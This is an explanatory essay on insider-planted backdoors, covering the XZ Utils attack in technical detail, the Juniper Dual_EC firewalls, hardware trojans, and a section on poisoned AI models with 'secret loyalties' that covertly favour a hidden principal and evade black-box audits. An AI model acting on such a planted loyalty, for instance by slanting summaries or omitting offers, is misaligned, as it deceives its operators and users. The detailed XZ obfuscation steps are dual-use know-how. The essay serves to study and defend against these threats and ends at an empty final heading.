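# Insider-planted backdoors in software and hardware, and what they show about AI

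## What an insider-planted backdoor is, and what the known cases can show

A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function in a product that gives whoever knows of it access or influence that the product's users did not agree to. An insider is someone with legitimate authority to change the product, such as an employee, a supplier, an executive, or a volunteer who maintains free software. When an insider plants a backdoor, the people who rely on the product have usually done nothing careless, because they got it from the right place and the right people made it.

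A programmer at an electronic lock company could add a few lines of code so that a certain key sequence opens the front door of a block of flats without leaving an entry in the log. The key sequence is the trigger, the input or condition that activates a backdoor. Opening the door without a log entry is the payload, what the backdoor does once activated. The supply chain is everyone and everything involved in making the lock and getting it to the building, including its designers, the chip supplier, the factory, the distributor, the installer, and the computers that turned the programmer's code into a working program. The chip supplier or the installer could have planted a similar backdoor. Tenants who test the lock with their own codes won't discover the backdoor, because the lock works normally with those codes.

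### Why an insider is different

An outside attacker has to defeat defences such as passwords or the access rules on a company's code. These defences are meant to stop people who aren't allowed to change the product, but an insider already has that permission. The Intercept (2024) made this distinction in its report on a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package common on Linux systems. It contrasted attackers who break into a developer's system with malicious insiders, who already have legitimate access.

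Software publishers digitally sign each release so that a user's computer can check who issued the file and whether anyone has altered it since. This check can catch a stranger who swaps the file on a download server, but it doesn't protect against the person who holds the signing key. Lasse Collin (2024), the founder of XZ Utils, wrote that his co-maintainer had both created and signed the backdoored files. Checking the signature would have correctly shown that the file came from someone entitled to publish it.

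### Three routes to the same position

The co-maintainer had not always been one. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the XZ Utils mailing list. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Tan sent more useful patches. Other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, complained that the project was moving too slowly and needed new leadership. By the end of December 2022 Tan was a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes to an open-source project and publish its releases. On 24 February 2024 Tan published a release archive with a backdoor in it. (A release archive is the packaged file from which others build a program. It may differ from the public source repository, and in this case it did.)

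Tan began as an outsider, earned insider status, and then used it. Even if Tan was an impostor throughout, Tan counts as an insider because the definition depends on authority rather than sincerity, and Tan had real authority by 2023.

In October 2008, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, released a version of ScreenOS, the operating system for its NetScreen firewalls, with a new random-number generator called Dual_EC. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the generator, and Juniper added it itself, so nobody needed to infiltrate the company at first. The firewalls also encrypted traffic between a customer's sites. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the traffic. Whoever picks one of Dual_EC's constants, called Q, can keep a matching secret number that makes the output predictable.

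Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions for *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* and concluded that, as far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. In questions to the NSA that Rep. Stephen Lynch's office published in 2021, members of Congress wrote that Juniper had confirmed adding Dual_EC at a customer's request but would not name the customer. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the Department of Defense, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees.

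The 2008 change was a backdoor in the sense used here only if somebody held the secret number that matched Juniper's Q, and Checkoway and colleagues write that they have no way of knowing whether anybody did. Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that it does not and will not put backdoors in its products. It seems clear that engineers acting with the company's approval built something that would work as a backdoor for anyone who held that number. That makes the case the best available example of an authorised change made at someone else's request, though a weaker example of a proven backdoor.

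In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's network and took over the mechanism by replacing Q with a constant of their own. Bloomberg identified them as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, and reported that they altered the code on the server where Juniper prepared new versions for its customers. Official releases contained the intruders' constant from September 2012 until December 2015.

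The label "insider" fits the 2012 intruders only loosely, because they had no authority over ScreenOS and had to break in to reach it. The case still belongs with the others because Juniper itself sent customers the altered code as an ordinary release, and they had no practical way to tell that it had been altered. Real insiders had also made the intruders' task much easier. Checkoway and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to add this kind of access to a program that lacks it must generally make a series of invasive changes, any of which a colleague might notice. Because of the insiders' work in 2008, the intruders needed to change little more than one constant and the expected answer to a self-test.

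The Juniper dates in the table come from Checkoway and colleagues. The XZ Utils dates come from Cox and from Andres Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the message that made the backdoor public.

| Case | Date of release | Route | Hiding place | Time undetected | How found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 24 February 2024 | Outsider who earned insider status | Test files, plus a script present only in the release archive | About five weeks | Freund looked into slow logins and memory-checker errors |
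| Juniper, 2008 | October 2008 | Authorised change at a customer's request | In the open, as a federal standard; a coding flaw disabled the step meant to mask its output | About seven years for the flaw; the weakness of Dual_EC itself was public from 2007 | Outside researchers took ScreenOS apart after Juniper's announcement of December 2015 |
| Juniper, 2012 | August to September 2012 | Intruder using the insiders' channel | One replaced constant | A little over three years | Juniper's internal code review; outside researchers then worked out what the change did |

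### The missing row: hardware

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture. Most companies that design chips now send layout files to an outside factory, called a foundry, and trust it to build what the files describe. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single person with access to those files could swap one standard building block of the circuit for another, and the normal production process would carry the change through to the finished chip. Inspectors can compare a suspect chip with a golden reference, a chip or design known to be clean, but close inspection usually destroys the chip, so they can examine only samples.

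Christof Paar of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy wrote in his 2022 lecture slides, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans*, that there were no true hardware trojans in the wild and that all examples came from academia. The literature on them is large even though nobody has publicly caught one. According to the same slides, 17 publications mentioned hardware trojans in 2007 and 1,140 did in 2021.

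The suspected case of hardware tampering that has drawn the most attention, according to *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023), involves a Syrian radar that failed to detect Israeli jets in September 2007. The survey considers tampering likely, but no government has officially released the details. Bloomberg also alleged that manufacturers had altered computer motherboards. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) reports that these claims met with scepticism, but that researchers have shown such attacks to be possible. Nearly everything the public knows about hardware trojans therefore comes from experiments in which researchers built the trojan themselves.

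### AI models and secret loyalties

The same is largely true of AI, although the product works quite differently. A language model takes in text and produces text, program code or commands to other software. Its developers start with an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and a training program adjusts them little by little until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on examples chosen to shape the model's conduct, for instance to make it refuse certain requests. The resulting weights, rather than written rules, determine how the model behaves, and no reviewer can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

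Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that tampering with ordinary software leaves altered code, which a security tool may flag, but tampering with training data leaves no altered code to find. This second kind of tampering, called data poisoning, means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In a simple case, the model learns to write insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears, and behaves normally the rest of the time. The phrase is the trigger and the insecure code is the payload, the same structure as in the lock on the block of flats.

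*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a more ambitious kind of planted behaviour. The paper calls a model secretly loyal if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the model's operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party.

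The definition excludes overt loyalty and emergent misalignment. Loyalty is overt if a developer's published rules require a model to favour the developer, and customers or governments can then object to it. In emergent misalignment, a model picks up bad behaviour that nobody wanted, and it serves no particular principal. Kwon and colleagues think this second difference helps defenders somewhat, since they can look for favouritism towards specific actors.

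Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises two dimensions along which secret loyalties vary. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty operates, from only when a narrow trigger fixed in advance by the attacker appears to whenever the model, which is continuously judging, decides the moment is right. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one act specified in advance to whatever it thinks would help.

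Suppose a hospital uses a model to help it buy equipment, and the model is secretly loyal to one manufacturer. If both the trigger and the behavior are narrow, the model recommends that manufacturer's scanner whenever a certain catalogue number appears in the request. If both are broad, the model looks for chances to favor the manufacturer in every conversation and chooses its own methods, such as slanting a summary of a rival's safety record or leaving out a cheaper offer. Mixtures are also possible. For example, the loyalty could lie dormant until the model receives a password, after which the model chooses its own methods.

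None of the older cases resembles the broad end of the range. The XZ Utils backdoor could run any command on a target machine, but a human attacker had to choose and send each command.

Researchers have already built AI models with narrow loyalties in the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes model organisms in three sizes. These are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it and test detection methods. Black-box auditing, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs, seldom caught the loyalty, even after the auditors learned who the principal was. The study left white-box auditing, which uses access to the model's internals, to later work.

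Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the greatest risk of someone planting a backdoor in earnest comes from leaders inside AI projects, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. This is a forecast, but if it is right, the closest precedent is Juniper in 2008 rather than XZ Utils, because the person who wants the backdoor would also be the one who approves changes.

### The selection problem

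We can study only the backdoors that someone has discovered, which rules out most of the statistics we would like to have.

Suppose people have planted *N* backdoors in widely used products, and each has a probability *p* of coming to light. The expected number of public cases is *N* × *p*. Three public cases could mean that people planted four backdoors and most were discovered, or that they planted three hundred and each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery. We can use the number of public cases to estimate *N* × *p*, but not *N* or *p* separately, however much we learn about XZ Utils. Cox rightly calls XZ Utils the first serious *known* attack of its kind on widely used open-source software, because earlier attacks may have gone undiscovered.

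The table's detection times of five weeks, seven years and three years have the same defect, because they cover only changes that people eventually found. A backdoor planted in 2012 and still undetected today would be missing from them, so the typical lifetime could be much longer than these figures suggest.

Backdoors with noticeable side effects are also more likely to be discovered. Freund noticed the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed logins by about half a second and caused errors in a memory-checking tool. If its builders had been a little more careful, he might not have noticed it. The 2012 change to a constant in Juniper's code had no such side effects. Checkoway and colleagues found that the altered versions seem to have produced output indistinguishable from that of earlier ones, so no test of the output could have exposed the change. Someone had to find it by reading the code,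 and nobody did for three years.

Somebody also has to make the discovery public. Freund posted his warning to an open mailing list within a day of alerting the Linux distributors. Companies and governments have more reasons to keep quiet, and may not understand what they have found. According to Bloomberg, Juniper detected the 2012 break-in at the time but thought it was a theft of trade secrets. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

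The shortage of public cases seems to be some evidence that clumsy backdoors are rare, because if they were very common, curious engineers should stumble on them more often than they do. But it gives no reason to think that well-made backdoors, which are the ones to worry about, are also rare.

Individual cases can still settle some questions. One signed and backdoored release is enough to refute the idea that a valid signature makes a program safe, and a detailed reconstruction can identify which checks were in place and why they failed. Measuring success rates requires experiments, in which researchers plant the flaws themselves and so know how many there were to find. Experiments also have a selection problem, because researchers must choose which flaws to plant. Dorschel and colleagues criticize an earlier study of chip inspection for replacing circuit elements more or less at random.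 A knowledgeable attacker would pick a replacement that looks the same under the microscope, and Dorschel's team found such replacements in all four chip technologies they examined.

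## Case report: how a trusted contributor hid a backdoor in XZ Utils

Lasse Collin designed the file format behind XZ Utils between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and Linux distributions came to depend on it. (A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of programs by different authors.) By 2021 Collin was maintaining the project almost alone, as an unpaid hobby. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) think this helped make the project a target, since it had a single developer, little traffic, and only about ten people active on its chat channel.

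### From first patch to maintainer

Tan's account on the code-hosting site GitHub, JiaT75, dates from 26 January 2021, according to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. On 29 October 2021 Tan sent the XZ Utils mailing list a settings file for text editors, the first of Tan's contributions in Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. A patch on 29 November dealt with an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which produce bit-for-bit the same program from the same source so that outsiders can check it. More patches followed, and they still look fine in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them on 7 February 2022.

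That April, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that patches sat on the mailing list for years, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's. On 19 May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. The next day Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded readers that this was an unpaid hobby project. On 14 June Kumar accused him of choking his own project. A week later Ens sympathised about Collin's health, told him to be aware of his limits, and suggested that he hand over one of the two versions. Kumar then publicly asked Tan why Tan couldn't just commit the patch. On 29 June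 Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

Nobody has proved that Kumar and Ens were fakes, but the circumstantial evidence is good. According to Cox, the journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked user databases. Securelist found similar misspellings and grammatical mistakes in the messages of Tan, Kumar and Ens. Przymus and Durieux compared the activity of the accounts around the project and found several with the same narrow focus, but no direct link between them.

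It is harder to judge how much the pressure achieved. Cox thinks it worked, but Collin brought up a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages. He needed help and Tan was providing it, so the pressure may only have hastened a promotion that was likely anyway. It also meant that other people were demanding the promotion, so Tan didn't have to.

Tan's authority grew gradually. By late September 2022 Tan was telling the mailing list what the next major release would contain. In October Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation. (Przymus and Durieux say Tan created the organisation on 12 December, which conflicts with Cox's dates.) In November Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached both of them, and on 30 December Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository. According to Collin's statement on the incident, Tan only ever had access to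 what GitHub hosted, not to the main website or its server.

Cox's timeline lists version 5.4.2, from 18 March 2023, as Tan's first release. Collin corrected this slightly in his review of Tan's commits on the Tukaani site. Tan signed the version's label in the repository, but Collin built and signed the archive. Tan then built the archives for five other versions, and Collin found nothing malicious in any of them. After the disclosure, Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's packagers had started using Tan's public key on 4 May 2023. By February 2024 they had relied on that key for nine months, and everything signed with it had been clean.

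Collin did supervise this work. His notes list many of Tan's changes that he corrected, simplified or reverted. When the file-ownership details in the 5.4.5 archive looked wrong, he kept asking about them, and Tan wouldn't admit to simply running the wrong packaging command. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong, and let the release go ahead.

Most of Tan's work was routine. Przymus and Durieux classified the lines that Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than source code. Tan also answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight commits, all from 2024, contained malicious code. The researchers conclude that it is very hard to tell such a person from an enthusiastic honest contributor. That seems right, and for most of 2022 and 2023 Tan may have behaved just as an honest contributor would.

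### Preparatory changes that looked innocent

XZ Utils computes checksums, which are short numbers used to detect damage to a file. Newer processors have instructions that speed this up. On 22 June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen proposed using a feature called GNU indirect functions, or ifunc, which lets a library hold several versions of one function. When a program starts, a small piece of code called a resolver picks the right version for the processor. Collin merged Jansen's patches and reworked the last one.

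The change made the software slightly faster. It also gave liblzma, the library at the core of XZ Utils, a legitimate reason to run code very early in the execution of any program that loaded it, and the backdoor later depended on this. Jansen then disappeared for nine months and came back to promote the backdoored version. Even so, Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether the patches were part of the plan or a genuine improvement that the attackers found useful.

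Two other changes concerned OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs huge amounts of malformed input to find bugs. On 20 March 2023 Tan changed the settings to receive its bug reports. On 7 July Tan switched off ifunc in the versions that the service tested, saying that it clashed with a tool for detecting memory errors. Cox acknowledges that the second change may have been innocent. The script that activated the backdoor was never in the repository, so a test version built from the repository would have been clean even with ifunc on. At most, the change helped the attackers by keeping the service from finding faults in the ifunc code that might have led someone to remove that code.

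On 19 January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to GitHub's free hosting service. This is an ordinary move for a small website, but it gave Tan control of the page. On 15 February Tan set the version-control software to ignore any file called build-to-host.m4, the name of the script that would later carry the trigger. Collin considers even this change correct in itself, because packaging tools generate a file of that name and it doesn't belong in the repository.

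A change at the end of February that disabled support for Landlock is much harder to excuse. Landlock is a Linux security feature that lets a program give up access it doesn't need, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. The build process checks for Landlock by trying to compile a tiny test program. Someone added a stray full stop to that program, so it never compiled, and the build always treated Landlock as missing. Collin calls this sabotage. Cox notes that Landlock confined the xz command rather than the library, so the change didn't help the attack on SSH and was probably groundwork for something else, which nobody has identified.

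Hindsight can also make ordinary changes look suspicious. People speculated a good deal about a commit in which Tan shortened the project's instructions for reporting security flaws. Collin says he had already asked Tan to simplify similar pages, and he thought the change reasonable. He did recall disagreeing with Tan about the disclosure deadline, which he wanted to set at 21 to 30 days and Tan wanted to keep at 90.

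### Why an SSH server loaded a compression library

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines and run commands on them. On most Linux systems, these logins are handled by sshd, a program in the OpenSSH package. It is an obvious target because it has to run with high privileges and is often reachable from the whole internet. Its developers know this and are careful about what code they accept.

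OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and several other distributions use systemd, a program that starts and supervises the services on a machine. They modified sshd to notify systemd once it had started. The usual way to do this is to call a function in a library called libsystemd, which depended on liblzma for other purposes. When Linux starts a program, it loads every library the program needs, and every library those libraries need, into the same memory. Code in liblzma therefore ran inside sshd and could alter it.

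Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS didn't make this modification, so their SSH servers were not exposed. On distributions that did, the dependency resulted from separate decisions by different groups. Even a thorough auditor of OpenSSH's own code would have found no mention of XZ Utils.

### How the code got into the library

On 23 February 2024 Tan added some test files to the repository. Developers of a compression library need such files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check how it handles bad input. Long before Tan arrived, the developers had written in the project's notes that many of the files were made by hand, byte by byte, and had no more readable source. Reviewers therefore had no reason to expect to understand a new one.

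Two of the new files contained the backdoor in scrambled form. One was named as a good file and the other as a corrupt file. Freund wrote in his first report that no test used them. Collin adds in his review that the test script picks up whatever is in the folder, so the project's tests would have tried to decompress both. The tests would have passed, because the good file decompresses and the corrupt one fails to.

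The files did nothing by themselves. The code that unpacked them was in an altered copy of a genuine script, build-to-host.m4, which Tan put into the release archives for version 5.6.0, on 24 February, and version 5.6.1, on 9 March. Release archives normally contain helper scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra one was not suspicious. Tan's copy had a higher version number than the original, a later copyright year and a few extra lines of obscure code. Cox (2024), in *The xz attack shell script*, thinks these differences would have looked fairly plausible to anyone who checked.

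Splitting the backdoor this way hid it from two sets of reviewers. People who followed the repository could see unreadable data but no code that unpacked it. Those who read the script in the archive could see that it looked for a file and processed the contents, but the script did not contain the malicious code. Distributions' packagers received both halves, but few people read generated build scripts line by line.

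In version 5.6.1 the unpacking went as follows:

1. The script searched the source folder for a file containing a certain pattern of hash signs and letters. Only the corrupt test file matched, so its name never had to appear in the script.
2. It swapped tabs with spaces and underscores with hyphens throughout that file. This undid the damage, and the file then decompressed into a second script.
3. The second script decompressed the good test file, which had junk mixed in with the useful data. It skipped 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, sixteen times over, then skipped another 1,024 and kept 939. That gave 16 × 2,048 + 939 = 33,707 bytes.
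4. It took part of those bytes, replaced each byte with another according to a fixed table, and decompressed the result into a third script.
5. The third script decrypted and decompressed another part of the same bytes. The result was the backdoor itself, a piece of compiled code of just under 89,000 bytes.
6. It then compiled an edited copy of a genuine XZ Utils source file, merged the backdoor into it, put the result where the build expected the genuine one, and deleted the leftovers.

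The third script first checked its environment. It stopped silently unless it was running on Linux on a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, with a particular compiler and linker, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. (RPM is the package format that Fedora and Red Hat use.) A programmer who downloaded the archive and compiled it outside a package build got a clean library. Freund thinks the package check was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. It would have made the problem harder for testers to reproduce too, and it reduced the number of places where something could visibly go wrong.

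The edits to the build instructions were scattered through a long file under names resembling those already there, and they included a block of variables that served only as a distraction. The edited source code called a function named _get_cpuid, where the original used __get_cpuid, with one more underscore at the front. Other parts of the backdoor were less tidy. The second script in version 5.6.1 tests five times in a row whether it is running on Linux, and the third tests once more, with a typo that makes the test useless.

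### How the backdoor took over a function at startup

When a program calls a function in another library, it looks up the function's location in a table in memory. Linux fills in this table as the program starts. An attacker who can overwrite an entry can make the program run code they choose, so hardened systems make the table read-only once it is filled. The backdoor had to change an entry before the table became read-only.

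Jansen's ifunc code let the backdoor run while it could still write to the table. The system runs ifunc resolvers while it is still filling in the table, and Tan's build script added a setting, where it was missing, to make sure this happened right at the start. The resolver called the false _get_cpuid, which started the backdoor.

The backdoor ran slightly too early, before Linux had filled in the table entry it needed to change. That entry was for RSA_public_decrypt, a function in a cryptographic library that sshd uses to check login credentials. Freund found that the backdoor therefore hooked into an auditing feature of the Linux loader, which can notify a tool each time the loader finds a function. When the loader reached RSA_public_decrypt, the backdoor substituted the address of its own code and removed the hook. Linux then made the table read-only as usual, which also protected the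 attackers' entry from being changed.

Much of the backdoor's startup code was there to hide it from people who might be looking for it. Freund found that it stayed inactive unless the program was called /usr/sbin/sshd, a language setting was present, and certain debugging settings were absent. It also stayed inactive if the environment variable TERM was set, which is normally the case when a person starts a program from a terminal but not when systemd starts it. When Freund first started sshd by hand to study the slow logins, he saw no slowdown.

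Securelist's *XZ backdoor story* describes two more precautions. The backdoor shut itself off if it found a particular 16-letter variable set to a particular value, presumably so that the attackers could protect their own machines. Its code also contained none of the readable names that analysts usually search for. Instead, it used a lookup structure to convert each name it encountered into a number, and compared that number. The name of the function that runs system commands, for example, became 0x9F8.

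### A command that only the attackers could send

Despite its name, RSA_public_decrypt checks digital signatures. An SSH client can present a certificate that includes the signer's public key. The server has to check the signature before it authenticates the client, so a stranger can make sshd pass any key they choose to this function. The main part of an RSA public key is a very large number called the modulus. The attackers' modulus held an encrypted command instead of a real key.

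Securelist's *XZ backdoor: Hook analysis* describes the tests that followed. The backdoor read three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, from the start of the modulus and calculated *a* × *b* + *c*. If the result was anything other than 0, 1, 2 or 3, the backdoor did nothing. Otherwise, it used the result to select one of four commands, then decrypted the rest of the modulus and checked a signature. The attackers had to send this signature with the command, and they used their private key to compute it from the command and a fingerprint of the server's own public key. The backdoor contained the public key matching the attackers' private key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one.

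This kept out rival attackers. Anyone who took apart the lock on the block of flats and read its code would learn the secret key sequence and could use it, but taking apart the XZ Utils backdoor reveals only the public key. Another spy agency or criminal group could know exactly how the backdoor worked and which machines had it, and still be unable to use it. Nor could anyone record a command sent to one server and send it to another, because *h* would be different and the signature would no longer match.

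The same design made infected servers hard to detect. If any test failed, the backdoor passed the login to the genuine function, and sshd behaved normally. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, passing on early findings in March 2024, pointed out that nobody could write a reliable tool to find infected servers over the network unless the backdoor had a bug. The attackers also hid the public key by spreading it over 456 ordinary processor instructions, each of which stood for one bit.

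Early accounts of what the backdoor could do differ from later ones. Valsorda described it as a way to run commands rather than to log in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) said this made perfect sense, because a login leaves a record. Securelist's later analysis found one command that ran whatever the attackers sent and two that let them log in, for instance with any user name and password. The backdoor could also suppress most of sshd's log messages, and it rewrote reports of successful logins as reports of failed ones, so an administrator reading the log would think the intruder had been turned away. A separate analysis of the code on the security site Openwall (2024) also lists replacements for sshd's logging function and for one of its login checks.

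### Repairs and pressure in March 2024

Debian took version 5.6.0 into its development branch on 26 February, and the next day Tan began emailing a Fedora packager to get it into Fedora 40. Then the attackers ran into two problems. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop linking to liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. This would apparently have cut the backdoor's route into sshd. On 4 March Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, started reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions in the function where the backdoor began.

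On 8 March, Tan committed a supposed fix for the errors. Cox describes this commit as misdirection. Tan actually fixed the errors the next day by replacing the two test files. Tan said that the originals came from random data on Tan's own machine, and that the new ones used a fixed starting value to make them easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

Replacing old test files is slightly strange, and the attackers seem to have realised this. The build script in 5.6.1 also searched the test folder for certain marker strings and would have run any script hidden between them. No file contained the markers yet, but the next time Tan wanted to change the build script, he could have added a new test file instead of replacing old ones.

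Jansen reappeared on 25 March and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Within two days, two accounts with similar throwaway addresses said they were getting the Valgrind errors and wanted the new version. A Debian contributor objected to anyone but the package's maintainer making such large updates, and asked whether the maintainer was still active. One of the two accounts replied that the policy debate could wait and that fixing the errors came first. The argument had some force, since the errors were real. Debian updated on 27 March. Tan asked Ubuntu to follow on 28 March, the day Freund privately warned the distributions.

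The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the attackers hurried because they knew libsystemd was about to drop liblzma, a plan that developers had mentioned in late January. Przymus and Durieux think Tan was aiming for Red Hat's next enterprise release, due at the end of April. Both explanations of the timing could be right. The backdoor got only into test and development versions, such as Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it.

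### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book about the case, argues that Tan may never be identified. Research since 2024 has clarified Tan's methods but added little about Tan's identity.

Much of the early detective work relied on time zones, which the version-control software Git stores with every commit. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), the programmer Alejandro Colomar counted 676 of Tan's commits at eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits China, the Philippines and part of Siberia, and 14 at two or three hours ahead. The 14 looked like slips by someone who had forgotten to fake the computer's time zone. Two days later Colomar withdrew that idea for the commits at two hours ahead, because Tan had re-applied some commits by Collin, who lives in Finland, and copied their dates. Collin's own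 review adds that he and Tan sometimes agreed to put a commit in the other's name.

The remaining 676 dates aren't strong evidence either. Chris Down (2024), replying in the same discussion, pointed out that Git doesn't verify these dates and that any remotely competent security agency would have disguised them. He suggested that it would be somewhat harder to fake when other people received Tan's work.

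According to Securelist, Tan committed the malicious code from 23 to 26 February and on 8 and 9 March, at times of day that don't match Tan's earlier habits. This might mean that a second person was using the account, that Tan was rushed, or that a team was taking turns. Haste would fit the March dates, when Tan was trying to get rid of the Valgrind errors before anyone looked into them, so the unusual hours are weak evidence for a second person.

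Securelist also describes three possible scenarios. In two, either a small team or one person with several identities planned the operation from the beginning. In the third, Tan was a real volunteer who earned his position honestly, and a team compromised him in early 2024. In that case, Kumar and Ens would have been genuine, if unpleasant, users.

The third story is possible, but several things count against it. Jansen supplied the ifunc code in June 2023 and returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored release, which links the attack to work done at least nine months earlier. Collin dates the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. Cox argues that development must have started well before 11 January, when Collin happened to rename a source file that the backdoor's build script needed to find. Freund pointed out in his first message that Tan had spent weeks discussing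 the supposed fixes with other developers, so Tan would presumably have noticed if somebody had merely stolen the account.

People suspected a government almost at once, and by 5 April 2024 TechCentral.ie's *Motivations behind XZ Utils backdoor may extend beyond rogue maintainer* (2024) was reporting rumours of nation-state involvement. The operation lasted more than two years, and the backdoor was designed so that no other attacker could use it. Both facts fit an intelligence service. But a criminal group planning to sell access would also want exclusive control, and it seems one very able programmer could have done the visible work in that time. No firmer evidence than this kind of reasoning ties any government to the account.

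Collin may have the best unpublished evidence. He worked with Tan privately for about two years, and much of their discussion was in chats that outsiders haven't seen. Collin has said he is writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, that it is taking much longer than he expected, and that he won't answer reporters in the meantime.

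## How the XZ Utils backdoor was caught, and what would have caught it sooner

Andres Freund, a database software developer at Microsoft, stressed in his report that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Over several weeks in early 2024, he had noticed odd behavior on computers running Debian's development version, where SSH logins used a lot of processor time and Valgrind reported memory errors.

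To measure the first problem, he tried to log in to his own machine under a user name that didn't exist. The server rejected the login after 0.299 seconds with a clean liblzma and after 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. The program on his side of the connection used the same amount of processor time in both runs, so the extra half second came from the server.

### Tracing the delay

The backdoor spent that half second looking for functions in symbol tables, which list the name of each function in a program or library and its place in memory. The backdoor searched these tables itself, and Freund identified this as the slow step. The attackers' precautions probably made it slower, because their code had to convert each name into a number before comparing it. sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for every connection, so the search ran again at every login, where somebody might notice the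 delay.

The attackers had also unintentionally given investigators a way to turn the backdoor off and on, by setting or clearing the variable TERM. This let Freund compare runs of the same program on the same machine with and without the backdoor. He could see the difference without logging in, because sshd took about 0.5 seconds to print its help text with the backdoor active and about 0.01 seconds without it. To find where the two kinds of run diverged, he used a feature of Intel processors that logs which way a program goes at each branch. He then had a debugger halt the program just before that point and examined what came next. One recording of a login showed that sshd's call to the function that checks signatures led into a compression library.

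At first Freund thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, and he wrote to Debian's security team. Then he found that the malicious line in the build script was in the project's own release archives but not in its repository. The people who would have read a bug report at XZ Utils seemed to be involved, so he warned the distributions privately. Debian went back to an older version the same day, 28 March. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that two days later Debian stopped building packages while it set up its build machines from scratch.

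### Earlier chances

Other people had come close to finding the backdoor. On 24 February, the day version 5.6.0 came out, it started crashing on Gentoo. The crashes seem to have come from an ordinary bug in the new ifunc code, which Tan fixed on 5 March. Gentoo's build didn't contain the backdoor, so anyone who investigated the crashes there would have found a real bug and stopped looking.

Red Hat's Valgrind errors of 4 March were the best chance to catch the backdoor before Freund did, because they pointed to the function where it began. Freund later explained that the errors occurred because data in memory was not arranged as the backdoor required. But people usually report such errors to the maintainer, who in this case was Tan. Tan released a decoy fix and then a real one that repaired the backdoor.

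The systemd change that would have kept liblzma out of sshd was part of a general effort to trim dependencies, and its developer apparently knew nothing of a backdoor. If the attackers had been slower, the change would probably have stopped the attack without exposing it, and Tan would have gone on running XZ Utils. On 20 March, Collin sent the Linux kernel's developers a patch that named Tan as joint maintainer of the kernel's own xz code. With a few more months, Tan could have gained a foothold there too.

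### Luck and openness

The Intercept described the discovery as inadvertent, and Przymus and Durieux call it lucky. It does seem to have begun by luck. If the backdoor had searched the symbol tables faster, logins would not have been slow, and the Valgrind errors alone had not led anyone to the backdoor. The discovery also depended on a user who cared about a half-second delay, had the skill to trace it, and happened to be running a test version of Debian.

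Luck played a much smaller part in the investigation that followed. Freund could compare the archive with the repository because both were public. His first public message already included the injected code, which Florian Weimer had isolated, and a script by Vegard Nossum for checking whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable. If XZ Utils had been a closed product, Freund could only have reported that the program was slow, and Tan would have been the person reading his report.

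Before that, though, openness had done little. Both halves of the backdoor were public for about five weeks, and nobody connected them. The distributions' habit of trying out new versions on test systems first limited the damage in the meantime, and sellers of closed software can do that too.

### Replaying the attack against known defences

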